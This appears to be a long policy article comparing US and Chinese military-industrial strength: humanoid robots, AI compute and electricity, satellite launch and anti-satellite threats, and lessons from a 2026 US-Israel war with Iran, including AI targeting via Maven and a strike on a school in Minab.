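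### Robots that build robots

Musk hopes to solve the shortage of factory workers with Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. In the Patel interview, he described a loop in which the robots start with simple jobs that run day and night, then help build more robots, which makes them cheaper. Grok, the AI model from his company xAI, could assign them tasks and have them build whole factories. In his view, a country making hundreds of millions of robots a year would be the most competitive "by far", however few people it had.

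The loop produces rapid growth only once robots can do nearly all of the work. If they do a share s of it, the same number of people can produce 1/(1 − s) times as much. Musk guessed that the third generation of Optimus might do 10 to 20 percent of the work that people now do in a Tesla factory, or perhaps more. A share of 10 to 20 percent would raise output per person by only 11 to 25 percent. A country with a quarter of China's workers would need robots to do three-quarters of the work to match China's output, even if Chinese workers were no more productive and had no new robots.

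Patel objected that China has more skilled workers and already builds more humanoids, so it would get through the loop first. If the number of robots doubles every year in both countries, a tenfold Chinese lead stays tenfold. America catches up only if its robot stock grows faster. If America's stock quadruples every year while China's doubles, the two are level after about 3.3 years (log 10 / log 2).

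AI might provide that faster growth if American robots could do jobs that Chinese ones could not. But the robots also need motors, gears and magnets. Musk told Patel that Optimus has no existing supply chain because Tesla designed almost every part from scratch, so production would start slowly. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the robot has about 10,000 parts, and the weakest supplier will determine how fast it can be produced. China makes most of the world's strongest magnets and has far more companies that can supply parts like these than the United States does.

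Tesla is well short of closing the loop. In 2026, it began early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. On a call with investors in October, Musk said that reaching this rate would take at least another year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. Tesla still has to improve the robots' AI and make sure that they don't wear out after a month.

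The robot's hands are the hardest hardware problem. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and they cannot heal as skin does. Tesla also lacks training data because, unlike with its cars, it has no fleet of working robots to learn from. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks.

If Tesla did reach a million robots a year, they would help American industry but not transform it at first. American factories employ nearly 13 million people, so if each robot did the work of one person, a year's output would add about 8 percent to that workforce. Robots that worked around the clock could add two or three times as much, provided they were as fast as people and seldom broke down.

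### How many robots each country has

Chinese companies dominate the small market for humanoid robots, although estimates of its size differ. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 19,000 of them from China (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). Two other research firms counted about 22,000 and 19,100 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

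These counts probably differ partly because the firms define "humanoid" differently. Even the lowest estimate of China's share is more than three-quarters. Tesla has not published how many robots it makes.

Shipping a humanoid doesn't mean it can do a worker's job, however. China's makers are still testing their humanoids on trial factory lines. Wang Xingxing, who founded Unitree, one of the two largest makers, thinks robotics has yet to reach its "ChatGPT moment", according to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026). Musk told Patel that Unitree's cheap robots are smaller and far less intelligent than Optimus. Musk is a competitor, but if humanoids need a breakthrough in AI before they can replace workers, today's shipments are a poor guide to who will benefit most. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk ranked Tesla first in humanoids but worried that Chinese companies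 would fill the next nine places. Those nine companies might matter more than Tesla in a war.

Factories already use industrial robots, mostly arms that weld, lift or assemble the same part over and over. China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, and the United States installed almost 38,500, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). China therefore installed about nine times as many. It had around 2 million at work, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), about five times as many as the United States.

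The United States has more robots per worker than China. It ranks eighth in the world, while China has 166 robots per 10,000 workers, according to another IFR release. This partly explains how America makes as much as it does with far fewer people. It also means China has more room to automate. China's metal and machinery companies, whose skills are close to those of weapons makers, installed 44 percent more robots in 2025 than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

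Robots would also help China cope with its ageing population and shortage of workers, which the International Federation of Robotics expects to keep Chinese demand for robots growing by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. If robots made population irrelevant, China would lose the advantage of having more workers than the United States, but a decline in its number of young workers would no longer hurt it.

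### AI workers need chips and electricity

A country's compute is a rough measure of how many AI workers it can run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by three figures from AI safety and the technology industry, argues that capable AI agents turn capital into labour. National power would then depend on how good a country's AI is and how many chips the country has to run it.

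The United States is far ahead of China in AI compute. It has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent of the new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. China has about 18 percent of the chips but about 10 percent of the computing power, because export controls and its reliance on weaker chip models leave it with slower chips. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

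The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, which is roughly the size of China's lead in new engineers, but the two leads do not cancel out. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), more than 60 of the world's largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, have as much computing power as about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 27 percent of the world total. That implies a world total equivalent to about 44 million H100s, with roughly 32 million in the United States and 4.4 million in China.

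If each country used a tenth of its compute for engineering, and one H100's worth could run one AI engineer, America would have 3.2 million AI engineers and China 440,000. Nobody knows the true number per chip, and today's agents cannot do everything an engineer does. But if they could, even China's 440,000 would be more than three times the number of engineers who graduate from American universities in a year. Both countries would then have plenty of engineers, and the next limit would be test ranges, factories and parts.

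Chip counts also don't measure how well each country uses its chips. Worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year while raw compute grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of compute could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. China can make up for some of its chip shortage by using its chips more efficiently, but American companies will make the same improvements.

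Musk told Patel that China would produce more than three times as much electricity as the United States in 2026, and treated this as a rough guide to industrial capacity. That multiple is probably too high, since in 2024 China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours and the United States about 4,400, a ratio of 2.3 to one.

China has plenty of power for AI but too few chips. If an H100's worth of computing uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 32 million H100 equivalents in America would need about 45 gigawatts, or 9 percent of the country's average electricity output. China could run the same number on about 4 percent of its own output. These figures are approximate, since newer American chips need less power and Chinese chips tend to need more. But they suggest that electricity will limit American AI before it limits Chinese AI. Factories such as smelters need electricity too, and robots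 cannot make up for a shortage of it.

A war over Taiwan would also threaten America's supply of AI workers. Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips there. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, but new chips would become scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China already has to manage with fewer Taiwanese chips and is spending heavily on making its own.

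### The industrial explosion

Some people expect AI to cause an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories and output grows far faster than in any previous economy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to war in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner imagining that "robot factories could churn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile".

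The argument is that AI able to do AI research would speed up progress, turning a small lead over rivals into a very large one. The resulting superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) would design better robots and better ways to make them, and the robots would supply the labour. If all this happened, a country could overcome a nine-to-one disadvantage in robots, because its own would multiply much faster.

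Many experts expect a less dramatic outcome, which Amadori and colleagues describe as the "replacement" view. AI takes over much of the work that people do but gives no country the means to overpower the rest. On this view, AI would make American factories more productive, but they would still face shortages of parts and materials, and China's factories would gain as well.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, write that even if it worked out how to build a complete missile defence, the speed of construction "may still rely on a nation's preexisting industrial capacity". Their reasoning is close to Patel's. The first robot factories would need steel, motors, machine tools and refined metals from existing factories, and China has more of those. Musk guesses that China refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined, and told Patel that America may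 need Optimus robots to build its own refineries.

A superintelligence might find ways around some of these limits. It could redesign motors to avoid Chinese magnets, or guide inexperienced workers through skilled jobs step by step, which would help American shipyards before robots were dexterous enough to do the work. Nobody can rule this out, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But even if it designed a better refinery, someone would still have to build it.

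How soon an explosion in the number of robots could affect a war depends on how quickly that number doubles. If America started with 20,000 working robots and the number doubled every year, it would take more than nine years to reach 13 million, about the number of people who now work in its factories. If the number doubled every six months, it would take less than five years. Tesla does not expect to deliver robots to other companies until the end of 2027, so even the faster rate would make little difference in a war this decade.

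## What a lead in space adds

Rockets and satellites are the main exception to China's lead in manufacturing. The United States already builds and launches far more of them than China does, so it could pursue an offset based on space without waiting for humanoid robots or new refineries.

"Space dominance" can mean cheaper launch, more satellites, better use of satellites in war, or the ability to stop an enemy from using its own. The United States clearly leads in launch and number of satellites. This lead helps in a war over Taiwan only if it lets American forces hit more targets and the satellites keep working once China attacks them.

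### Rockets and satellites

American companies made 193 orbital launches in 2025 and China made 93, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. The American total includes launches from New Zealand by Rocket Lab, an American company. The gap in what the rockets carried was much wider. The table's other figures for 2025 come from Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026), and its incomplete totals for 2026 come from *Satellite statistics*, a tally by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell on Jonathan's Space Pages.

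| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches, 2025 | 193 | 93 | 2.1 |
| Satellites and other payloads, 2025 | 3,719 | 371 | 10 |
| Mass to orbit, 2025 (tonnes) | 2,921 | 338 | 8.6 |
| Payloads, 2026 so far | 2,617 | 345 | 7.6 |
| Mass to orbit, 2026 so far (tonnes) | 1,811 | 214.5 | 8.4 |

One company accounts for most of the American lead. SpaceX flew its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times in 2025, while ten Chinese organisations flew 25 types of rocket, averaging fewer than four flights per type. Manufacturers usually cut costs by making the same thing over and over, which favours China in most industries but the United States in rockets.

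SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch is about $74 million, or roughly $4,200 a kilogram with a full load. Its own costs are lower. In 2020 an executive put the cost of a launch with a reused booster at $28 million, or about $1,600 a kilogram. Chinese prices are harder to establish, but satellite operators there seem to have paid around 50,000 yuan ($7,000) a kilogram in recent years. LandSpace, a Chinese rocket company, is aiming for 20,000 yuan.

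LandSpace hopes to get there by reusing its boosters. When Semafor made its case for space in June 2026, it reported that China still had no reusable rocket. On 10 July, a Long March 10B booster returned from the rocket's first launch and landed in a net on a platform at sea. No other rocket's booster had survived its maiden flight so cleanly, according to *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (Billings, 2026). LandSpace's Zhuque-3 landed on legs in the desert on 19 August (Xinhua, *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land*, 2026).

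Recovering a booster saves money only if it flies again. China planned to refly the Long March booster before the end of 2026, while SpaceX has been reflying its boosters since 2017. SpaceX is also testing Starship, a much larger rocket designed so that both stages can be reused. Starship reached orbit in September 2026, and in November SpaceX caught the upper stage for the first time.

The gap in launches has narrowed a little, though. The Falcon 9 made its 126th flight of 2026 on 4 December (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*). At that pace it will finish the year with about 136 flights, down from 165 in 2025. China made 70 launches in the first nine months of 2026, up 19 percent, according to *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The article calls them all commercial, but 70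 is probably the national total.

Most American satellites belong to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, which passed 10,000 working satellites early in 2026. China is building two similar networks. Guowang, which is state-backed, had 282 working satellites on 22 November, including test models, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Xingwang Statistics*. Qianfan, based in Shanghai, had 217 in August, and Xinhua's *Chinese Lijian-2 rocket launches new group of satellites* (2026) reports that it received another 18 in November. Sixteen of the 18 satellites in Qianfan's second batch have failed, according to Jonathan's Space Pages.

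China's plans are far bigger. China in Space's *China's mega-constellations mega-article* lists Guowang's targets as 310 satellites in 2026, 900 in 2027, and 3,600 a year from 2028 to 2030. By late November 2026, Guowang had launched only 113 operational satellites that year. Its rockets usually carry nine at a time, so 3,600 a year would take 400 launches, more than the whole world made in 2025. To reach that rate, China will need rockets that are bigger or much fuller, and probably reusable.

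The American lead is much less clear in satellites that watch the Earth. The US Space Force estimated in 2025 that the PLA could use more than 510 satellites that collect intelligence with cameras, radar or radio receivers. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, had launched more than 200 small ones in about two years. It also has older, larger satellites, but their number is secret. The ten-to-one American lead in payloads is therefore mostly a lead in communications.

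Cheap launch could also make new uses of space affordable, such as missile interceptors in orbit. SpaceX wants to put AI data centres there, where solar panels get nearly constant sunlight, and early in 2026 it applied for permission to launch up to a million satellites to do so. That might ease the shortage of electricity for American AI. But the plan is still a proposal, and the computers would have to radiate all their heat into space and would be hard to repair. Semafor, which is enthusiastic about space, doubts whether the plan can work.

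### Finding a ship and hitting it

An American bomber or submarine that wants to hit a Chinese ship hundreds of kilometres away cannot see it. Satellites can help at each step of the kill chain:

1. Detection: radar satellites send out pulses and build a picture from the echoes, which works at night and through cloud. Other satellites listen for the ship's own radar and radio.
2. Identification: analysts or software compare these signals, and photographs if the sky is clear, to tell a troop transport from a fishing boat or a decoy.
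3. Tracking: the ship keeps moving after the satellite has passed, so another satellite has to find it again and match it to the earlier sighting.
4. Communication: relay satellites carry the position to a commander, and then to the crew who will fire.
5. Guidance: GPS satellites tell the missile where it is, and a data link can tell it where the ship has gone. The missile's own seeker takes over for the last part of the flight.

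Large numbers of satellites help most with tracking. A satellite in low orbit travels at more than seven kilometres a second and sees any one place for only a few minutes. A ship moving at speed v for a time t could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)². At 30 knots, or 56 kilometres an hour, the circle grows quickly:

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest the ship could have gone | Area to search |
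|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 333 km | 349,000 km² |
| 30 minutes | 28 km | 2,400 km² |
| 5 minutes | 4.6 km | 67 km² |

If one satellite passes over an area of sea every 12 hours, 24 evenly spaced satellites pass every half hour, and 144 pass every five minutes. The area a ship could have reached since it was last seen grows with the square of the time between passes, so ten times as many satellites leave a hundredth as much sea to search. For tracking ships, many small satellites with mediocre sensors can therefore be better than a few superb ones. An invasion fleet could cross the Taiwan Strait in less than five hours, so satellites that passed only every six hours might miss the crossing.

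An LRASM anti-ship missile flies at roughly 900 kilometres an hour and would take about 33 minutes to cover 500 kilometres. In that time, a fast ship could travel 31 kilometres. The missile's seeker can search some of the area where the ship might be, but updating the ship's position during the flight improves the missile's chances of finding it.

Better tracking could partly make up for a shortage of missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of America's 400 LRASMs would find the right ship using old positions, and 60 percent using fresh ones. The number that found a target would rise from 120 to 240. To get the same result with old positions, the Pentagon would have to spend $1.2 billion on another 400 missiles and wait several years for them. But once the missiles ran out, the satellites could still track the next wave of transports but not stop it.

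*The Arsenal of Democracy* argues that the side with better scouting usually wins a naval engagement, because finding the enemy first lets it strike first. At the Battle of Midway in 1942, American aircraft found and sank Japanese carriers that Japan could not replace in time. The article argues that if the United States can keep its own sensors working and disrupt China's, it can stay competitive even if it falls behind in other areas. This comes close to claiming that space alone could offset China's advantage.

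The claim is strongest for fights far out at sea. In the Taiwan Strait, both sides already know roughly where the invasion has to go, and Taiwan can watch it with coastal radars and drones as long as they survive, so a lead in space would matter more to American crews firing from a distance than to Taiwanese soldiers near the beach.

### How China would find American ships

China has built a similar system to find American aircraft carriers. It combines satellites, drones and over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect ships far beyond the coast. Groups of Yaogan satellites pick up a ship's radio and radar signals and locate it by comparing when each signal reaches each satellite.

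Yaogan-41, launched in 2023, avoids the gaps between passes by orbiting about 36,000 kilometres up, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can keep the western Pacific in view all day. Its pictures are coarse from that distance, but analysts at CSIS estimated that it could make out objects about 2.5 metres across. That is enough to detect a carrier more than 300 metres long, at least in daylight and clear weather. China also has a radar satellite in a similar orbit.

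China could use this information to aim its DF-26 missiles, which can reach Guam. It has about 550 of them and 300 launchers, according to *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe, 2026), an article by a retired US Air Force Reserve officer. One version can attack ships, but nobody outside China knows how many of the 550 are that version. The DF-26 is a ballistic missile and arrives within minutes, so the carrier has less time to move than it would against an LRASM. But the missile's seeker has only seconds to find the ship during the dive.

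No navy has faced this system in combat. American ships would turn off their radars, send out decoys and jam the satellites. If that disrupted any step in targeting, the missiles would probably miss.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence of how useful a large satellite network like Starlink is in war. On the morning of the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Within days, SpaceX turned on Starlink over Ukraine and began delivering terminals.

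Soldiers used the terminals to send live drone video to artillery crews and headquarters, which shortened the time between spotting a target and shelling it. Ukraine also steered explosive boats through Starlink, far beyond the range of an ordinary radio. Russia tried to jam the network and sometimes succeeded locally, but SpaceX responded by changing the software, often within days. Russia did not shoot down any of the satellites, although it had destroyed one of its own in a test three months before the invasion.

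But the network had a single owner, who could decide where it worked. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and later said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The Pentagon has paid for some of Ukraine's service under contract since 2023, and SpaceX sells governments a separate military version called Starshield.

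Russian troops used Starlink too, on smuggled terminals. In early 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry limited service to registered terminals, which cut off many Russian units. This kind of control could give the United States some power to deny an enemy the use of space without firing at anything. Washington also has reason to worry about who makes that decision. Musk, who runs SpaceX, has a big Tesla factory in Shanghai that Beijing could seize or close.

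Ukraine's experience is good evidence that such a network can survive jamming and hacking by a capable enemy, but it is little guide to whether Starlink would survive China, which has more ways to attack satellites and more to gain from doing so. The network can also fail without being attacked. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it was out along the entire front.

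### Ways to attack satellites

Jamming is the easiest method. A jammer drowns out a signal with noise, and GPS is especially vulnerable because its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. The effect is local and ends when the jammer stops. Starlink is harder to jam because its terminals use narrow beams and keep switching between satellites. A simulation published by Chinese researchers in 2025 found that blocking it across Taiwan would take roughly 1,000 to 2,000 airborne jammers. Keeping that many drones aloft under fire would be very difficult, but China is better placed than any other country to build enough of them.

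Ground-based lasers can dazzle a passing satellite's camera, and a powerful one could damage the camera permanently. They need clear weather and don't affect radar. A cyberattack could do far more damage, because all the satellites in a network depend on shared software and ground stations. The fault of July 2025 showed that one error can disable thousands of satellites at once, however many spares are in orbit.

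China can also destroy satellites. In 2007 it destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March 2025 concluded that China had fielded ground-based jammers, lasers and anti-satellite missiles. That month the Space Force's second-in-command described five Chinese objects manoeuvring around one another in orbit as practice for "dogfighting". In 2022 a Chinese satellite took hold of a dead one and towed it out of its orbit, a technique that is useful for clearing debris but would also work on someone else's satellite.

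Independent analysts are somewhat more cautious. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that surveys anti-satellite weapons every year, judged in 2025 that China's missiles could probably hit satellites in low orbit but that its ability to reach higher ones was still experimental. It noted that countries in current wars have used only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming. McCabe, writing in 2026, counts anti-satellite weapons among nine military "revolutions" under way in China, and believes Chinese planners see American forces as powerful but brittle. Some reports describe China's main anti-satellite missile as a modified DF-21 on a mobile launcher. If so, the United States would have trouble finding the launchers before they fired, and outsiders could not tell how many there are.

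*The Arsenal of Democracy* gives its strongest warning about America's best reconnaissance satellites, which are few and fragile. It predicts that China will develop new ways to threaten them over the next five to fifteen years and notes that America cannot yet absorb such losses.

### Destroying a satellite and replacing it

How much large numbers help depends on the price of each satellite. China does not publish what its interceptors cost, so suppose that each successful hit costs $20 million. A Starlink satellite costs about $1 million to build, by outside estimates, plus about $1 million for its share of the launch. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency pays about $18 million for each of its small military satellites, including launch. A large reconnaissance satellite can easily cost $1 billion. Because China is the one shooting, a high cost-exchange ratio (the cost of a hit divided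 by the cost of the satellite) favours the United States.

| Satellite | Cost to replace | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink | $2 million | 10 |
| Small military satellite | $18 million | 1.1 |
| Large reconnaissance satellite | $1 billion | 0.02 |

China would spend ten times as much as the United States if it attacked Starlink satellites, and about as much as the United States if it attacked small military satellites. Against a large reconnaissance satellite, it would spend two cents for every dollar of damage. The Pentagon therefore gets much less protection from using many small satellites if it pays military prices for them.

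China would also run out of interceptors. McCabe puts China's entire stock of medium-range ballistic missiles at 1,300. If each were an interceptor and hit a different Starlink satellite, the network would lose about 13 percent of its satellites. At the 2025 rate, American rockets would launch that many in a little over four months.

That comparison leaves out debris. Trackers had catalogued about 32,000 objects in orbit by the end of 2025, so eleven hits that each produced as much debris as the 2007 test would double the number. Most fragments at Starlink's altitude, around 500 kilometres, fall back and burn up within a few years, but those in higher orbits can last for centuries. The Space Review's *Developing and testing China’s Guowang constellation* reports that Guowang is to have 6,912 satellites at more than 1,100 kilometres. Debris at that height would endanger them long after a war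 ended. China also keeps a crew on a space station in low orbit. As Chinese networks grow, Beijing has more reason to prefer jamming satellites to destroying them with missiles.

A nuclear explosion in orbit would avoid the cost problem. In the months after the United States set one off in 1962, radiation trapped by the Earth's magnetic field disabled several of the two dozen or so satellites then in orbit. Such an attack would damage every country's satellites, including China's, and would risk a nuclear war. It would make the most sense for a country that had already lost the use of space or had never needed it much.

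### Who needs space more

In the earlier calculations, China benefits from a long war because it adds more weapons each month. With satellites, the United States starts with more than China and adds about ten times as many each month. The best argument that space favours America is therefore that it could win a war of attrition between satellites with the factories it already has.

The usual reply is that the United States has more to lose in space. China would be fighting near home, where its forces can communicate over buried fibre-optic cables and short radio links, and find targets with coastal radars and aircraft. It could target a fixed site such as the runway at Kadena without a same-day satellite image. American forces would be spread over thousands of kilometres of ocean and have fewer substitutes for satellites.

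Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing all satellites would reduce the effectiveness of American weapons by half and of Chinese weapons by a tenth. American effectiveness relative to China's would fall by about 44 percent (0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56). So even if the United States had ten times as many satellites, China could gain relative to the United States by making space unusable for everyone.

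However, China, like America, depends more on space the farther from home it fights. To hit a carrier 2,000 kilometres from its coast, China needs satellites or a substitute for them, but aircraft and drones would be easy to shoot down that far out. McCabe reports that China is deploying a new missile, the DF-27, which may reach 8,000 kilometres and has an anti-ship version. The more China relies on such missiles to keep American ships away, the more it would lose if the United States jammed or blinded its satellites. The US Space Force already has ground-based jammers for this purpose.

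The reply is therefore strongest for a fight confined to the strait and weaker for one that spreads across the Pacific. It is also weaker than it was ten years ago, because China can no longer cut off American communications by destroying a handful of satellites. But it still applies to finding targets, because the United States relies on a limited number of expensive sensors and China has hundreds of its own.

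American forces can reduce the risk by practising without satellites. Missiles can navigate for a while by measuring their own motion, drones can relay messages, and submarines can find ships by sound. The cheap scouting drones that *The Arsenal of Democracy* recommends would help too, but China is better than the United States at making them, which is not true of Starlink satellites.

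## The 2026 Iran war as a test

The closest real test of the AI-and-space argument is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States and Israel had better AI, satellites and aircraft and struck first, while Iran relied heavily on cheap missiles and drones. The first campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April.

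Heavy fighting resumed in July, and the war is not over. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 4 December the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, tankers were again under attack in the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable.

### What each side did

The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By the ceasefire, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, an average of about 333 a day.

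Iran fired back at once. According to Scharre in Foreign Affairs, it launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones over the 39 days. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, counts more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days. It reports that after a week, missile launches had fallen by 90 percent and drone launches by 83 percent.

If both counts are right, Iran fired about 1,700 missiles after the fourth day, or nearly 50 a day. That is hard to reconcile with a lasting 90 percent fall from 125 a day. Either launches rose again later or Scharre's total includes missile types that CSIS left out. Either way, Iran kept firing until the ceasefire.

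The Pentagon lists 15 American deaths and 417 wounded in the first campaign. *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026) puts the totals for the whole war at 23 deaths and 865 wounded by late October. Enemy fire killed 11 of the 23, and six others died when a refuelling tanker crashed in Iraq. Thousands of Iranians died.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, including 49 drones, nearly all of them MQ-9 Reapers. Friendly fire destroyed three F-15E fighters, and American forces destroyed six of their own aircraft during rescue operations. Iran appears to have shot down only three crewed aircraft.

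Iran did some of its most serious damage to equipment on the ground. At Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, it damaged five refuelling tankers and directly hit one of America's roughly 15 E-3 radar aircraft. It also damaged at least one of the radars that guide THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than the Patriot can reach. The United States has received only 13 of those radars. In May the Pentagon put the cost of its operations at nearly $29 billion, according to Air Data News.

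### What AI contributed

Maven began as a tool for labelling drone video. It is now a system, built by the software company Palantir, that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports. Senior American officials said it picked out the most important targets in Iran and helped choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). AI tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, according to an official statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

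*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from finding a hidden launcher to displaying a known base on a map. The military had built the language model Claude into Maven before the war but has not published an account of what Claude did.

AI may have contributed less to the first day's strikes than their speed suggests. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites already on its lists. American planners had had years to list Iran's bases. Hitting 1,000 of them in a day also took many aircraft and missiles.

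A shortage of targets was not the main limit on the campaign either. AI can reportedly help process 5,000 targets a day, 15 times as many as American forces struck on average. In July Iran was still fighting, even though Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, had reportedly told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted".

There is little public evidence on how well Maven works. Civilian harm rose when American forces began using an early version in Somalia, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the AI reduced it. According to Pentagon figures from a 2024 report cited by Air Force Times, the software was about 60 percent accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather. The software has probably improved since, but the public record does not show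 by how much.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

President Trump said on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran had done it. The next day Bellingcat, which investigates using public images and records, said it had authenticated video of a Tomahawk hitting next to the school, according to ProPublica. American officials have since told reporters that the United States was responsible. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

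Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date and that officers believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Decoder describes flawed databases and says the military missed a note identifying the school. The accounts disagree about AI's role. News reports summarised by O'Connor blame too much reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings, while Semafor's sources blame people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

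Both explanations could be partly right. The error may have been in a database for years, while officers working through hundreds of targets a day had less time to notice it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. Better use of software might also have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts want an automatic check against public maps. In a war with China, bad data would kill civilians and also waste scarce missiles.

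### How many missiles the war used

The table shows CSIS's April estimates. The Patriot and THAAD ranges come from *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). The SM-3 figures come from the Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026) and include only an upper estimate of use. The Tomahawk and JASSM stocks are rough figures, calculated from the estimate that American forces fired about a third of each.

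| Missile | Stock before the war | Used by the ceasefire | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | about 3,000 | more than 1,000 | about a third |
| JASSM | about 3,000 | about 1,100 | about a third |
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% |
| THAAD | 360 | 190–290 | 53–81% |
| SM-3 | 410 | up to 250 | up to 61% |

Cancian and Park estimated the prewar stocks from budget documents. They added up about 20 years of deliveries, roughly a missile's shelf life, and took off 5 percent for training and testing. They then subtracted the missiles that American forces had fired in earlier campaigns or sent to Ukraine. They estimated interceptor use in the Iran war by combining Pentagon statements with data from Gulf countries, a list of the forces in the region and past patterns of use. The Tomahawk and JASSM figures come from officials who reportedly shared them with journalists.

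These estimates can be far off. In July, CSIS raised its estimate of the prewar THAAD stock from 360 interceptors to 452, and put the number left at 234 to 278 (Korte 2026, *Stars and Stripes*). Its April figures had implied that only 70 to 170 were left. Factories had delivered no THAAD interceptors since August 2023, so new production does not explain the difference. Over the same period, the estimate of remaining Patriot interceptors fell to between 759 and 827, about a third of the prewar stock.

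Officials have repeatedly denied there is a shortage. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said the military "has everything it needs to conduct this campaign". Trump said stocks were sufficient but added, "For some of the more sophisticated stuff, we'd certainly like to have more", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. But in August an unnamed official called crucial stocks "extremely low", according to ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026).

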